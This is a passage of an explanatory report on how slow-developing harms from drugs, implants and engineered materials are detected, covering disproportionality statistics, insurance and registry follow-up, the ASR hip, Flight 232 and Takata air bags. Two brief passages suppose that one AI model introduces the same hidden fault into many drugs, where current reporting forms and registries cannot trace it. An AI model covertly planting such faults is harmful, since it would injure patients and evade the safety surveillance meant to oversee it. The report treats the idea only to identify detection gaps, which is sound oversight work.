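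The search cannot compare the rate of illness in users and non-users, because a reporting database does not show how many people took each drug. Analysts compare reports with other reports instead, a method called disproportionality analysis. They sort the reports into four groups:

- A: the drug of interest, with the illness of interest
- B: the drug of interest, with any other illness
- C: any other drug, with the illness of interest
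- D: any other drug, with any other illness

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) divides the odds of the illness among the drug's reports by the odds among all other reports:

ROR = (A/B) / (C/D) = AD/BC

Suppose that a database holds 1,000 reports about a new drug, of which 20 mention liver failure, and 500,000 reports about other drugs, of which 1,000 do. Then A = 20, B = 980, C = 1,000 and D = 499,000, and the ROR is about 10.2. Its 95% confidence interval is

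exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D)),

which here runs from 6.5 to 15.9. The Dutch reporting centre, Lareb, treats a pair as statistically notable if the lower limit is above 1. Some other methods also require at least three reports.

An ROR of 10 does not mean that users are ten times as likely to suffer liver failure. If patients sent in another 9,000 reports of a harmless rash from the same drug, B would rise to 9,980 and the ROR would fall to 1.0, even though the risk of liver failure had not changed.

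### When the late cases are missing

Most side effects never reach a database. In a still widely cited 2006 review of 37 studies from 12 countries, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) lists poor knowledge of the reporting systems, conflicts of interest and forgetfulness among the possible reasons.

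Surprisingly, under-reporting on this scale need not hide a signal. If nine in ten reports of every kind are missing, the four counts shrink together and the ROR stays the same, though with a much wider confidence interval. The damage comes when the missing reports are mostly those of one drug's late cases:

| Reports received | A | B | C | D | ROR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 499,000 | 10.2 | 6.5 to 15.9 |
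| One in ten of every kind | 2 | 98 | 100 | 49,900 | 10.2 | 2.5 to 41.9 |
| One in ten of this drug's liver failures, and all the rest | 2 | 980 | 1,000 | 499,000 | 1.0 | 0.25 to 4.1 |

If liver failure were equally under-reported for every drug, C would also fall to 100 and the ROR would return to 10.2. But under-reporting of a delayed harm is unlikely to be equal across drugs. A doctor will probably suspect an antibiotic if the patient's liver fails in the second week of treatment, but may not even know about a drug the patient stopped taking six years before the liver failed.

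Karimi, Star and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Duration of Treatment on Reported Time-to-Onset*, found a pattern in VigiBase that fits this explanation. They compared reports of hepatitis for six drugs usually taken for three weeks or less, such as ciprofloxacin, with reports for six taken for three months or more, such as simvastatin. The typical reported delay between starting the drug and falling ill was 7.5 days for the short treatments and 28 days for the long ones. An earlier study followed patients with drug-induced liver injury directly, many of them made ill by antibiotics, and found a median delay of 42 days.

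The likely reason is that doctors and patients seldom suspect a drug once treatment has ended, so the database captures mainly the early cases. Karimi and colleagues assumed this and did not measure it, and the two sets of drugs may also differ in how quickly they injure the liver. The team also had to discard 41% of the hepatitis reports because a date was incomplete or looked like a guess. Still, the finding is discouraging for short treatments. If a COVID-19 patient who had taken baricitinib for two weeks developed a cancer in 2035, probably no one would report it as a side effect.

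The delay before a reaction could help identify real reactions, since these should show a typical interval and coincidences should not. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* (Scholl, van Hunsel and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 38,017 Dutch reports covering 3,247 pairs of drug and reaction. It compared the delays for each pair with those for the same reaction with other drugs, and counted a reaction as genuine if the drug's official product information listed it. Depending on the minimum delay and number of reports, the method found only 8% to 34% of the genuine reactions, while the ROR found 60% to 87%. Nearly everything either method flagged was genuine.

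The ROR did even better on the slower reactions, though "slower" here meant a median delay of at least 60 days, not years. Every pair in the study also had at least five reports, so the 87% does not cover reactions that nobody had connected with the drug. And some reactions may have been added to the product information because a high ROR had drawn attention to them, which would make the method look better than it is.

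### How long detection has taken

Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, measured how soon a statistical signal appeared in the FDA's database for six pairs of drug and reaction. Signals appeared within 2 to 10 months for the three reactions that were on the label when the drug went on sale, and after 19 to 44 months for the three that were not. The sample was very small, all six pairs had attracted heavy media coverage, and the team excluded cancers and other reactions that develop slowly. The figures are therefore closer to a best case than to an estimate for delayed harms.

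The slowest of the six to produce a statistical signal was pancreatitis with the diabetes drug exenatide. The FDA issued its first warning in October 2007, after reading 30 individual reports, but the signal emerged only in 2008, and publicity from the warning may have helped to produce it. For all three unlisted reactions, reports arrived much faster after an FDA warning. With the antibiotic telithromycin, the median time from falling ill to the report reaching the FDA dropped from 327.5 days to 16. Hashiguchi and colleagues recalculated the results as if every late report had arrived within 15 days of the illness, and found that the exenatide signal would have appeared in the first five months.

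Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, according to a summary in katheride's *Hot Topics*. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had received a new boxed warning (the FDA's strongest kind), a safety announcement or, in three cases, been withdrawn. The median time to the first such event was 4.2 years. Drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence of benefit, had about twice the rate of events.

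Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), extended this work to 560 drugs approved up to 2019 and found safety actions for 23.2%. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time from approval to the action was 3.1 years for those approved before a 2007 law giving the FDA more power to monitor safety took effect, and 1.8 years for those approved afterwards. Cancer drugs with accelerated approval seem to need safety actions especially often. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026) found them for 36 of 52 drugs, after a median of 2.2 years, although it also counted less serious label changes.

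These studies include only harms that somebody found, and the typical drug in the two larger studies had been followed for only about twelve years, so they don't show that regulators find most harms within about four years. A drug with an undiscovered slow harm is counted as having no safety event. The same method would have counted DES that way in 1959, twelve years after the FDA approved it for preventing miscarriage.

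Onakpoya and colleagues identified 462 medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of side effects, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. Case reports were the best available evidence for 71% of the withdrawals. The median delay before any country withdrew a drug was 18 years from its launch and 6 years from the first published report of the reaction. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were 10 and 3 years. Some of that improvement must be an artefact of the review ending in 2013, because a drug launched in 2000 could not have had a recorded delay longer than 13 years. Reliance on case reports also declined, from 85% of withdrawals among drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% among those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the second group contained only 26 drugs.

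Reporting databases have had some success with cancers that develop slowly. *Evaluation of adverse drug reactions in cancer-related settings using diverse real-world data* (Inose, 2026) reviews the case of methotrexate, a common treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. Doctors began publishing cases of lymphoma in patients taking it in the early 1990s. Disproportionality analyses later linked lymphoma to methotrexate taken together with newer arthritis drugs, and insurance records showed that the cancers typically appeared several years after treatment began.

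But methotrexate was an easier case than most. Patients take it for years, so many were still on it when the lymphoma appeared, and their doctors could see the prescription. Some of these lymphomas also shrink when the patient stops the drug, which is a strong clue even in a single patient. Analysts therefore already knew what to look for when they searched the databases. A cancer that appeared long after a short treatment, and did not respond to stopping it, would offer none of these advantages.

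### What AI adds, and what the forms leave out

AI tools mostly speed up work that staff at companies and reporting centres already do. They pull drug names and symptoms out of free text, suggest standard terms, find duplicates and rank reports by how soon a person should read them. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), whose expert groups write much of the international guidance on drug safety, has published principles for such tools, including human oversight in proportion to the risk.

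Reading reports faster could have helped with exenatide, where the FDA was already receiving the evidence in individual reports, but it can't help when nobody has reported the harm. A tool that ranks reports could even make late harms harder to find if its developers trained it on past signals. Most of those signals involved quick reactions, so the tool might learn to give reports with long delays a low score. AI may be more useful for searching ordinary medical records, which can show both a cancer and an old prescription even if nobody has connected them.

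None of the main reporting forms records how a drug was discovered. The FDA's MedWatch form has fields for the product's name, manufacturer and lot number, the dose and dates, and whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped the drug. The British Yellow Card covers much the same information, and E2B, the international electronic format for exchanging reports, also has no field for a drug's origin. Doctors could hardly be expected to know it. The omission makes no difference when detecting a harm from one drug, because the drug's name is enough. But if one AI model had introduced the same hidden fault into several drugs, each drug might have too few reports to stand out. To pool the reports, an analyst would need a list from another source of the drugs that the model had helped to design.

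## Registries and long-term follow-up studies

A database of spontaneous reports records illnesses but not how many people could have fallen ill. In a planned follow-up study, researchers list everyone who took a drug or received an implant, follow them for years, and compare their rate of illness with that of similar people who did not. A registry is a standing list of this kind. Researchers can also build a list afterwards from insurance claims or medical records, which, as *Electronic health records to facilitate clinical research* notes, can provide realistic event rates.

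Planned follow-up can detect a harm even if nobody suspects the product, as long as the earlier prescription and the later illness are both on record and researchers can match them to the same person. For slow harms, this matching is usually the weak point.

### How losing track of users hides a harm

Suppose 100,000 people take a drug that raises their rate of a cancer by half (RR 1.5), but only from ten years after they start. From then on, an average of 75 of them would develop the cancer each year instead of 50. If researchers can follow everyone, they will probably notice the increase, because there would be 63 or more cases in about 93% of years with the drug, but in fewer than 5% of years without it.

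Now suppose only 5% of the users are still in the data after ten years. The relative risk is the same, but the researchers expect 2.5 cases a year without the drug's effect and 3.75 with it. They would need at least six cases in a year to rule out chance to the same standard, and would usually see fewer.

| Users still visible | Cases a year without the drug's effect | Cases a year with it | Chance that one year's count stands out |
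|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (all) | 50 | 75 | 93% |
| 5,000 (5%) | 2.5 | 3.75 | 18% |

Combining data from several years helps, but slowly. It would take twenty years of data on the 5,000 to match one year of data on the 100,000, and by then thirty years would have passed since the first dose.

*Sequential tests for monitoring methods to detect elevated incidence*, which simulated cancer monitoring in the German state of Lower Saxony, found that detection depended mainly on the expected number of cases. The method could reliably find districts with a doubled risk within ten years if the cancer was at least as common as kidney cancer, but not for mesothelioma or acute myeloid leukaemia. Case reports, by contrast, work best for rare cancers.

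### How long Americans stay in the data

For the United States, 5% is a realistic figure. Most working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer and may lose or change it when they change jobs. Fang, Frean and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Disenrollment and Reenrollment Within US Commercial Health Insurance Plans, 2006-2018*, studied three million members of Anthem, one of the country's largest insurers. Each year 21.5% of them left. After five years, 25% had stayed without a break, or 35% counting those who had left and come back. If members kept leaving at the same pace, about 6% would still be continuously enrolled after ten years. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because people who have stayed for five years are less likely to leave.

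When a patient changes insurers, the old insurer's records omit any later cancer, and the new insurer's records may lack the earlier drug. If researchers draw their comparison group from the new insurer's members, they may count a former user as someone who never took the drug. Such errors make users and non-users look more alike and hide part of the harm.

The FDA's main system for active safety monitoring, Sentinel, relies largely on insurance claims. In 2007, Congress ordered the agency to set up such a system. Participating insurers and health systems hold their records in a common format and analyse them with standard programs. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* (Desai, Matheny and colleagues, 2021) reports that claims give a complete record of members' outpatient prescriptions, medical visits and hospital stays while they are enrolled. A typical study compares new users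 of one drug with new users of another.

Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) reports that the database holds more than 1.3 billion person-years of data across 371 million patient identifiers, an average of only 3.5 years per identifier. Sentinel Initiative's *New-Onset Cancer & Duration of Follow-up* examined people with one of nineteen cancers who had been enrolled for at least a year before diagnosis. Their median enrolment before diagnosis was 2.3 to 3.6 years, depending on the cancer. The study concluded that the data may cover enough time to study cancers that a drug causes relatively quickly. Records of this length would be far too short to link DES to the cancers it caused in daughters 15 to 22 years after exposure in the womb.

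### When the FDA judges Sentinel insufficient

Before the FDA can order a company to run a safety study, the law requires it to find that side-effect reports and Sentinel's standard analyses would not be enough. FDA staff write down the reasons, which creates a public record of Sentinel's gaps. From 2016 to 2021, tumours were the second most common subject of these findings, after harm to pregnancies and unborn children.

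From 2022 to 2024, the FDA found Sentinel insufficient for 134 safety concerns. Apart from those about pregnancy, the most common reason was a lack of clinical detail, such as laboratory results, which affected 60 concerns. Too short an observation time affected 25. The Sentinel Operations Center attributes this problem largely to cancer, which usually takes a long time to develop. That is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown by type of illness, which lists only four concerns about tumours.

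The FDA is now adding electronic health records to Sentinel, which will supply many of the missing laboratory results. The records are less likely to lengthen follow-up because, as Desai and colleagues point out, most American record systems miss care that patients receive elsewhere. Linking each person's records across insurers would help more with slow harms. The Sentinel Operations Center considers this possible with funding, privacy-preserving ways to match people, and agreement among the organisations that hold the data.

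Denmark's continuous records have helped researchers find a delayed drug harm. Every resident has one identification number for life, which links the national prescription and cancer registers. In 2018 Sidsel Arnspang Pedersen and colleagues used these registers to study hydrochlorothiazide, a blood-pressure drug on sale since 1959. People who had taken at least 50,000 milligrams, or about five and a half years of a typical daily pill, had roughly four times the usual risk of squamous cell skin cancer. A Sentinel study then also found a raised risk, and the FDA added the risk to the drug's label in 2020. So Sentinel can sometimes help detect a slow-developing cancer, at least when patients take the drug for years and other researchers have already identified what to look for. Even with good registers, the discovery came almost sixty years after the drug's launch, partly because the Danish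 prescription register had data only from the mid-1990s.

### The ASR hip

The best-known success of a registry involves the ASR (Articular Surface Replacement), an artificial hip launched in 2003 by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company. One version capped the head of the thighbone, an operation called resurfacing, and the other replaced the head completely. In both, a cobalt-chromium ball moved against a cup of the same alloy. Surgeons hoped that metal would outlast the usual plastic lining in younger, more active patients.

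European rules did not then require companies to test hip implants such as DePuy's ASR in patients. *Out of joint* (Cohen, 2011) reports that DePuy tested the ASR on simulators, machines that measure how a joint wears, and met the European standards. In patients, however, the implant's two metal surfaces could wear quickly and shed particles that destroyed the surrounding muscle and bone.

Australia's national joint replacement registry was the first in the world to notice problems with a DePuy hip implant sold in two versions, one for resurfacing and one for total replacement. The registry records each hip replacement and each revision (a later operation to replace or remove parts of the implant). *What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011), an account by the registry's director, dates its first published concern about the resurfacing version to 2006. In 2007 the registry classed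 that version as an outlier because its revision rate was more than twice that of all other resurfacing devices combined, a statistically significant difference. It classed the total replacement version as an outlier in 2008. DePuy withdrew both versions from Australia in December 2009 and from the rest of the world in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted them in about 93,000 patients.

| Time since surgery | Data from | Resurfacing version revised | Total replacement revised |
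|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Australia, 2007 | 5.2% | not yet an outlier |
| 5 years | Australia, 2010 | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| 5 years | England and Wales, 2010 | about 12% | about 13% |
| 6 years | Australia, 2011 | 11.1% | 13.6% |

Surgeons expect to revise about 1% of hips a year, so the ASR's two-year figure was already more than double the normal rate. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* cites a five-year revision rate of 10.9% for the ASR, compared with 4% for all other resurfacing devices in the Australian registry. In *Framing the failure of medical implants*, Maniatopoulos, Hopkins and colleagues (2019) give a ten-year revision rate of 44% for the ASR, when British guidance calls for less than 5%.

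### Why the registry was fast

The registry identified the resurfacing devices as an outlier in 2007, when few patients had received them. Even by the end of 2009, Australian surgeons had implanted only 1,167. The registry could detect the problem with so few patients partly because the harm was common and began early. If the devices had failed at the normal rate for fifteen years before their failure rate suddenly rose, the registry would have found nothing unusual in 2007.

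The registry's completeness also mattered. Okafor, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) report in *Are joint replacement registries cost-effective?* that every Australian hospital and surgeon doing these operations takes part. A patient who moves from Perth to Sydney and has the hip replaced there therefore stays in the data, unlike an American who changes insurers. The records also identify the exact device, so analysts could compare the ASR with other implants used in the same operation.

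A revision is easy to count, and Cohen quotes Graves calling it an "unambiguous end point". But counting revisions misses patients who live with the pain and those whose tissue is deteriorating without symptoms. The count also depends on whether doctors are looking for problems. In Britain the ASR's recorded revision rate had been 7.5% until the regulator issued an alert in 2010 about all metal-on-metal hips, after which revisions rose rapidly.

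Individual reports gave a much weaker warning. Companies had to report early revisions to the Australian regulator, but the Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*, part of a Senate inquiry, found that Johnson & Johnson had submitted only 69 reports about the ASR before the withdrawal and 332 more in the fifteen months after it.

### Why action still took three years

The registry could publish its findings but had no power to remove a device. That decision lay with the Therapeutic Goods Administration, Australia's regulator, and with DePuy. The registry sent them 17 warnings between 2007 and 2009, according to a presentation by Graves that Cohen cites.

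Much of the delay came from a dispute over what was causing the failures. DePuy maintained that surgeons were positioning the cup badly. In 2007 the regulator's expert group also thought the difficulty of the operation might explain the failures, and it recommended extra training. This was a reasonable hypothesis, and the registry had data to test it. If poor technique were to blame, surgeons who did the operation often should have had fewer failures, but Graves said their failure rates were the same as those of surgeons who did it rarely.

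Bureaucracy caused further delay. In September 2008 the registry told the regulator that both versions were outliers, but the expert group did not meet between June 2008 and December 2009. An official told the senators that the agency had been reviewing how it handled registry data, including whether it was treating companies fairly. One patient received a resurfacing device in November 2008, more than a year after the registry had reported the device, and learned of the problem from television.

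By the time of the Senate inquiry, the registry had identified 76 devices with high revision rates, and only 15 had left the market. Regulators have reasons not to ban every outlier. Some devices do badly because surgeons use them in difficult cases, and an analyst who compares hundreds of products will find a few that look bad by chance. But the same caution can also keep a defective product on the market. In Britain, surgeons from the University Hospital of North Tees took their own evidence to the regulator in April 2010. One of them, Tony Nargol, told Cohen that officials had said they could not ban the ASR because they would be sued. The agency denied that the threat of legal action would ever influence it this way.

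The registry reduced harm before the recall, because Australian surgeons read its reports and used the ASR less. Okafor and colleagues, one of whom works at the registry, estimate that its benefits up to 2022 were worth about ten times its cost of A$42 million. The estimate depends on a model of how many revisions Australia would have had without a registry.

Registry data could link the harm to the ASR hip implant, but not to the property of the implant that caused it. Graves wrote in 2011 that it was still unclear why the hip wore so fast. Evidence on the cause came from other sources. Derek McMinn, who had designed a rival implant, criticised the ASR's shallow cup in a 2005 debate, and in 2008 the North Tees researcher David Langton reported that the cup's edge was rubbing against the ball.

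### Fifteen years of follow-up for gene therapies

In its guidance, the FDA asks developers of gene therapies that insert DNA into a patient's chromosomes to follow every patient for 15 years. It recommends examining patients at least once a year for the first five years and contacting them at least once a year for the next ten, which can be by telephone or questionnaire. For therapies whose DNA mostly stays outside the chromosomes, it usually recommends up to five years of follow-up.

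The difference reflects how long the risk lasts, since an inserted gene stays in the patient's cells permanently. But 15 years was a judgement about what would be long enough and practical, because nobody had measured the longest possible latency. It looks sensible so far, since the blood cancers described earlier appeared within eight years of treatment in both the Paris trial and the Skysona trials. But none of the Skysona patients had reached 15 years when doctors reported those cases in 2024, so later ones may still appear. For CAR-T therapies, which use engineered immune cells to attack cancer, the FDA has advised doctors since 2024 to monitor patients for new cancers for life.

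It is too early to know how many patients will complete the follow-up. The leukaemia treatment Kymriah, the first such therapy to reach the US market, won approval in August 2017, so its first commercial patients won't reach 15 years until 2032. If 3% of patients drop out each year, 63% will remain after 15 years, falling to 46% if the annual dropout rate is 5%. Many patients are children, who will grow up, move away and perhaps stop answering questionnaires about a disease they no longer have.

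The developer may not last 15 years either. Bluebird bio, which developed Skysona, was short of cash when it sold itself to private investors in 2025, less than three years after the therapy's approval. A buyer takes over the duty to follow patients, but it's less clear who would follow them if the company closed. The same problem could arise with small AI drug companies.

### Whether companies finish the studies they owe

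When the FDA approves a drug despite an open question about its safety or benefit, it can require the company to answer that question in a later study. A 2017 analysis by Steven Woloshin and colleagues found that about a fifth of the post-approval studies companies had taken on in 2009 and 2010 had not started five to six years later, and only slightly more than half were complete.

Drugs with accelerated approval need particular attention because the FDA relies on a later trial to confirm their benefit. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 104 such approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of them, at least one trial had passed its original completion date. The figure of 35 leaves out trials that had already finished late. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* defines delay more broadly, to include requirements that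 a company met, or that the FDA dropped, after the deadline. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

Postapproval trials can miss slow harms even when they finish on time. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* examined accelerated approvals from 2009 to 2018 and found that the later trials were typically not much longer than those that had supported approval. Most of these later trials are meant to show that a drug works, so a company could complete all of them and still know nothing about cancers that start in the tenth year. China's conditional approval of the Westlake COVID-19 pill likewise depends on further evidence, but patients take the pill only briefly, and researchers testing whether it works would have little reason to follow them for a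 decade.

### Why a registry is silent about AI

Analysts can compare only the groups that a registry's records let them separate. The Australian registry recorded the model of each hip implant, so its analysts could compare the ASR with other implants. If an AI system had designed the ASR's cup, they would have found the same excess of revisions but could not have learned from the data that AI was involved.

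The ASR also shows how a fault in a shared part can go unnoticed. Its resurfacing and total replacement versions used the same cup. The registry reported the resurfacing version in September 2007 and the total replacement a year later, and Graves told the senators that nobody had immediately connected the two, according to the Parliament of Australia. Almost four in five of the Australian patients had received the total replacement. If the regulator had suspected the cup in 2007, it could have examined both versions at once.

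An AI model that helped design several drugs would be much harder to spot than a shared cup, because the drugs might have different makers, treat different diseases and have no visible part in common. Suppose twenty drugs shared a hidden fault and, as in the earlier example, each had 3.75 cancers a year against an expected 2.5. No single drug would stand out, but together they would have 75 cases a year against an expected 50. As with spontaneous reports, analysts could add up the cases only if they knew which drugs the model had worked on. A registry could record this by tagging each product with the model and the step it performed. Even then, the excess would only give investigators a reason to open the design records, because the twenty drugs might also share a target or a chemical group that people had chosen.

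## Investigations of materials that failed after years in service

A registry can show an excess of failures only after many have occurred, but an engineer can sometimes find the cause from one broken part. This is possible because solids keep physical traces of how they failed, such as where a crack began and what it grew from. Engineers need manufacturing records to find other parts with the same flaw, but these records have often been poor.

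### The fan disk of Flight 232

On 19 July 1989 the fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, burst over Iowa. The disk was a 168-kilogram titanium wheel that held the fan blades. Its fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the plane's control surfaces. The crew steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died, one of them a month later.

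Most of the disk turned up in cornfields that October. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a crack had started at a cavity 1.4 millimetres long on the wall of the disk's central hole. The metal around the cavity contained too much nitrogen, which made it hard and brittle. Titanium absorbs that much nitrogen only while it is molten, so the flaw must have formed when the supplier melted the metal. According to the records, that was on 23 February 1971, more than 18 years before the crash.

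The crack surface also showed when the crack had grown. Each flight loaded the disk, advanced the crack a little and left a fine ridge. The number of ridges was close to the disk's 15,503 flights, so the crack must have started growing almost as soon as the engine entered service.

The crack surface had a discoloured patch about 12 millimetres long. Chemists found traces of the fluorescent fluid that United's inspectors used to reveal cracks on the same surface, which meant that the crack had already been open during an inspection. The NTSB concluded that the patch showed the crack's size at the last inspection, in April 1988, and that the inspectors could have detected the crack then. The flaw came from the melting furnace, and either cleaner metal or a better inspection would have prevented the accident, but the NTSB gave United's inspection and quality control procedures as the probable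 cause.

The manufacturer, General Electric (GE), had also checked the disk. Its ultrasonic test could detect this kind of flaw only if it contained cracks or holes, and the cavity probably opened later, during final machining. GE also etched the disk with acid to reveal irregular metal, but did so while about four millimetres of surplus titanium still covered what would become the finished surface. The NTSB concluded that etching the finished disk would have exposed the flaw.

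GE had calculated that a flawless disk would last at least 54,000 flights before a crack began, and the regulator divided this by three to set a limit of 18,000. This margin did not help because most of a sound disk's life passes before any crack forms, and this disk had a flaw that cracked almost immediately. The NTSB later recommended assuming that every critical part contains a flaw just too small to detect, and inspecting often enough to catch it as it grows.

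### Two disks with the same serial number

Alcoa, which forged the disks, recorded that it had cut eight from a single block of titanium supplied by TIMET. Their serial numbers ended in 381 to 388, and the disk that failed was 385. GE had no record of 381 but had records of two disks numbered 385. It had rejected one in June 1971 after an ultrasonic test picked up an echo. The other passed in September and went into the engine.

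The investigators used shipping records to rule out the possibility that GE had confused the two disks and installed the rejected one. An outside laboratory had the rejected disk from 7 to 31 January 1972, and GE shipped the engine containing the other disk on 22 January.

Investigators could not settle where the metal had come from. GE's parts list gave both the TIMET block and a block from another supplier, RMI, as sources for number 385. RMI had made its block by a process that regulators had restricted for rotating engine parts after an engine failure in Rome in 1970. Alcoa's records indicated that nobody cut the RMI block until March 1972, after the engine had shipped, and that all of it went into other aircraft parts.

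Chemical analysis did not resolve the conflict. The seven disks that investigators could examine, including the broken one, fell into two groups by their trace elements. TIMET and GE concluded that TIMET had not made four of them, including the one that failed. RMI replied that all seven could have come from one melt, and that its own block could not have produced the failed disk. The NTSB reached no conclusion about the source.

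This uncertainty widened the search for other dangerous disks. GE had recalled the six surviving disks that the records linked to the same block, and one contained a similar flaw. It also called for inspections of 52 disks that shared raw material with the block and 213 made by the same melting process. But if the records were wrong about the metal, other disks from the bad block could still be flying under serial numbers that nobody suspected. In July 1990, GE therefore added 119 disks that Alcoa had forged, in case errors in the records had affected them, which brought the search to 390 disks.

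Investigators could not find Alcoa's test results for the forgings, and Alcoa had not been required to keep them that long.

### How Takata's air bags became dangerous

Most of Takata's air bag inflators became dangerous only with age, unlike the fan disk, which was flawed from the start. An inflator is a steel canister of propellant, which burns in a crash and fills the bag with gas. Some of Takata's burst and threw metal fragments at the people in the car. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States, where about 67 million air bags from 19 vehicle manufacturers are under recall. Claims Journal (2022) puts the number recalled worldwide at more than 100 million.

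Some early airbag inflators burst because Takata had made the propellant badly. The later failures were harder to explain, because Takata had apparently made those inflators as designed and they had passed every acceptance test. *Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D*, a 2016 review for NHTSA, found that the laboratories working on the problem agreed on the cause.

The main propellant was a pressed powder containing ammonium nitrate, which absorbs water. Over the years, moist air seeped past the inflator's seals. As the car warmed by day and cooled at night, small crystals of ammonium nitrate merged into larger ones and left pores between them. Undamaged propellant burns in layers from the outside. In the damaged propellant, hot gas entered the pores and much of the material burned at once. The pressure, which normally peaks at about 40 megapascals, reached 80 to 100, and the steel broke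 apart. A second propellant, used to ignite the first, delayed the damage for years by absorbing moisture, but it released some of it in very hot cars.

The shortest time between manufacture and rupture in a properly made inflator was about seven and a half years. Takata and its contractors fired more than 220,000 inflators in tests and dismantled more than 27,000. With so many, they could compare inflators by age, climate and car model, as epidemiologists compare groups of patients, and see the damage in inflators that had not yet burst.

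### Predicting the time to failure

The consulting firm Exponent built a computer model that adds up the moisture moving in and out of the propellant over the years. In the model, rupture becomes possible once the total reaches 8% of the propellant's weight. Blomquist reports that, for the inflator type that ruptured most often, the model predicted this would take 8.3 years in Miami and 9.0 in Houston. In the hot, humid region that includes both cities, inflators of this type first ruptured in their ninth year.

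A group of ten carmakers commissioned another model from Northrop Grumman Innovation Systems (NGIS), whose engineers adapted methods for predicting how rocket motors age. NGIS's *Predictive Aging Model Final Report* estimates how many years pass before an inflator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of rupturing if it deploys. The figures below are for the same inflator type.

| City | Exponent: years until rupture is possible | NGIS: years until 1 in 10,000 risk, hottest cars | NGIS: same risk, coolest cars |
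|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | 8.3 | 9 | 21 |
| Phoenix | 11.8 | 16 | 23 |
| Detroit | 14.5 | 21 | more than 30 |

The models' predictions nearly match for hot cars in Miami, where many inflators had already aged long enough to fail, but differ by more than six years for Detroit. Part of the gap may come from the models' different definitions of failure, but both were also based on less evidence from colder places, where the damage takes longer to appear. TK Global, Takata's successor company, cautions that its forecasts become less certain the further ahead they extend.

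This uncertainty matters most for Takata's newer inflators, which contain a drying agent and a different propellant. The oldest had been in cars for only about ten years when NGIS studied them. NGIS's estimates for one of these designs, in the hottest cars in Miami, ran from 16 years to more than 30. NGIS saw no immediate threat but recommended a modest monitoring programme for the inflators at highest risk. Unlike counting injuries, such a programme could detect deterioration before anyone was hurt.

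### Serial numbers and climate zones

Carmakers first tried to recall only the inflators they believed Takata had made badly. In April 2013 Toyota began a recall in which dealers inspected each front passenger air bag and replaced only the affected inflators. Toyota Canada's *Toyota Notifies Owners of Modified Remedy Procedure* (2014) announced that the supplier's serial numbers had missed some inflators that might be involved. Owners therefore had to bring back cars that had passed inspection. Toyota (2015) told its American dealers that the revised recall required a new inflator in every included vehicle.

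Even a perfect list of badly made inflators would have missed the ones that deteriorated with age. For those, the useful information was how old an inflator was and where the car had been. NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* (2016) divided the country into three zones, and a new round of recalls that May began with the oldest cars in each:

| Zone | Climate | Projected years until unsafe | Model years covered in May 2016 |
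|---|---|---|---|
| A | hot and humid | 6 to 9 | 2011 and older |
| B | moderate | 10 to 15 | 2008 and older |
| C | cooler and drier | 15 to 20 | 2004 and older |

Blomquist gives 15 to 25 years for Zone C. Takata had to declare the remaining inflators of this kind defective in stages by the end of 2019. According to an NHTSA letter, the order of repairs also depended on the inflator's position in the car.

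New tests could change which vehicles a recall covered. NHTSA's *Third Amendment to the Coordinated Remedy Order* records that six passenger inflators ruptured in tests that Takata reported in late 2015, after which the company extended two of its recalls to later model years.

Even after an inflator is traced to a car, the owner still has to be persuaded to bring the car in. NHTSA said that older vehicles are repaired at much lower rates than newer ones, although in this case older inflators are more dangerous. According to Claims Journal, Ford said it had sent more than a hundred notices and a canvasser to one owner's home before a fatal crash in the unrepaired vehicle. The trade newsletter Dealership Guy's *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced* (2026) cites a CARFAX estimate that more than 4.8 million vehicles still have defective inflators.

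### What accelerated ageing can miss

Accelerated ageing tests rely on heat because many chemical reactions speed up with temperature, according to the Arrhenius equation. The acceleration factor, which is the number of years of use that one year of testing represents, is

exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

Here T_use is the temperature in service and T_test is the temperature in the test, both in kelvins, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Ea is the activation energy, the energy barrier the reaction must overcome. A reaction with a higher barrier speeds up more when heated.

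A laboratory might test a material at 65 °C (338 K) that will be used at 25 °C (298 K). If the material's activation energy is 0.7 eV, it ages about 25 times faster in the test, so a sample that survives one year in the oven should survive 25 years in service. If the true value is 0.5 eV, it ages only about 10 times faster. The same test result would then support a claim of 10 years, and a material guaranteed for 25 years could start to fail in its second decade.

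Laboratories estimate the activation energy by testing the material at several temperatures. If it is 0.7 eV, the material would degrade 3.8 times as fast at 85 °C as at 65 °C. If it is 0.5 eV, the material would degrade 2.6 times as fast. A careful laboratory can usually tell these two values apart, but a small error in the measured rates becomes a large error in the predicted rate when engineers extrapolate to 25 °C.

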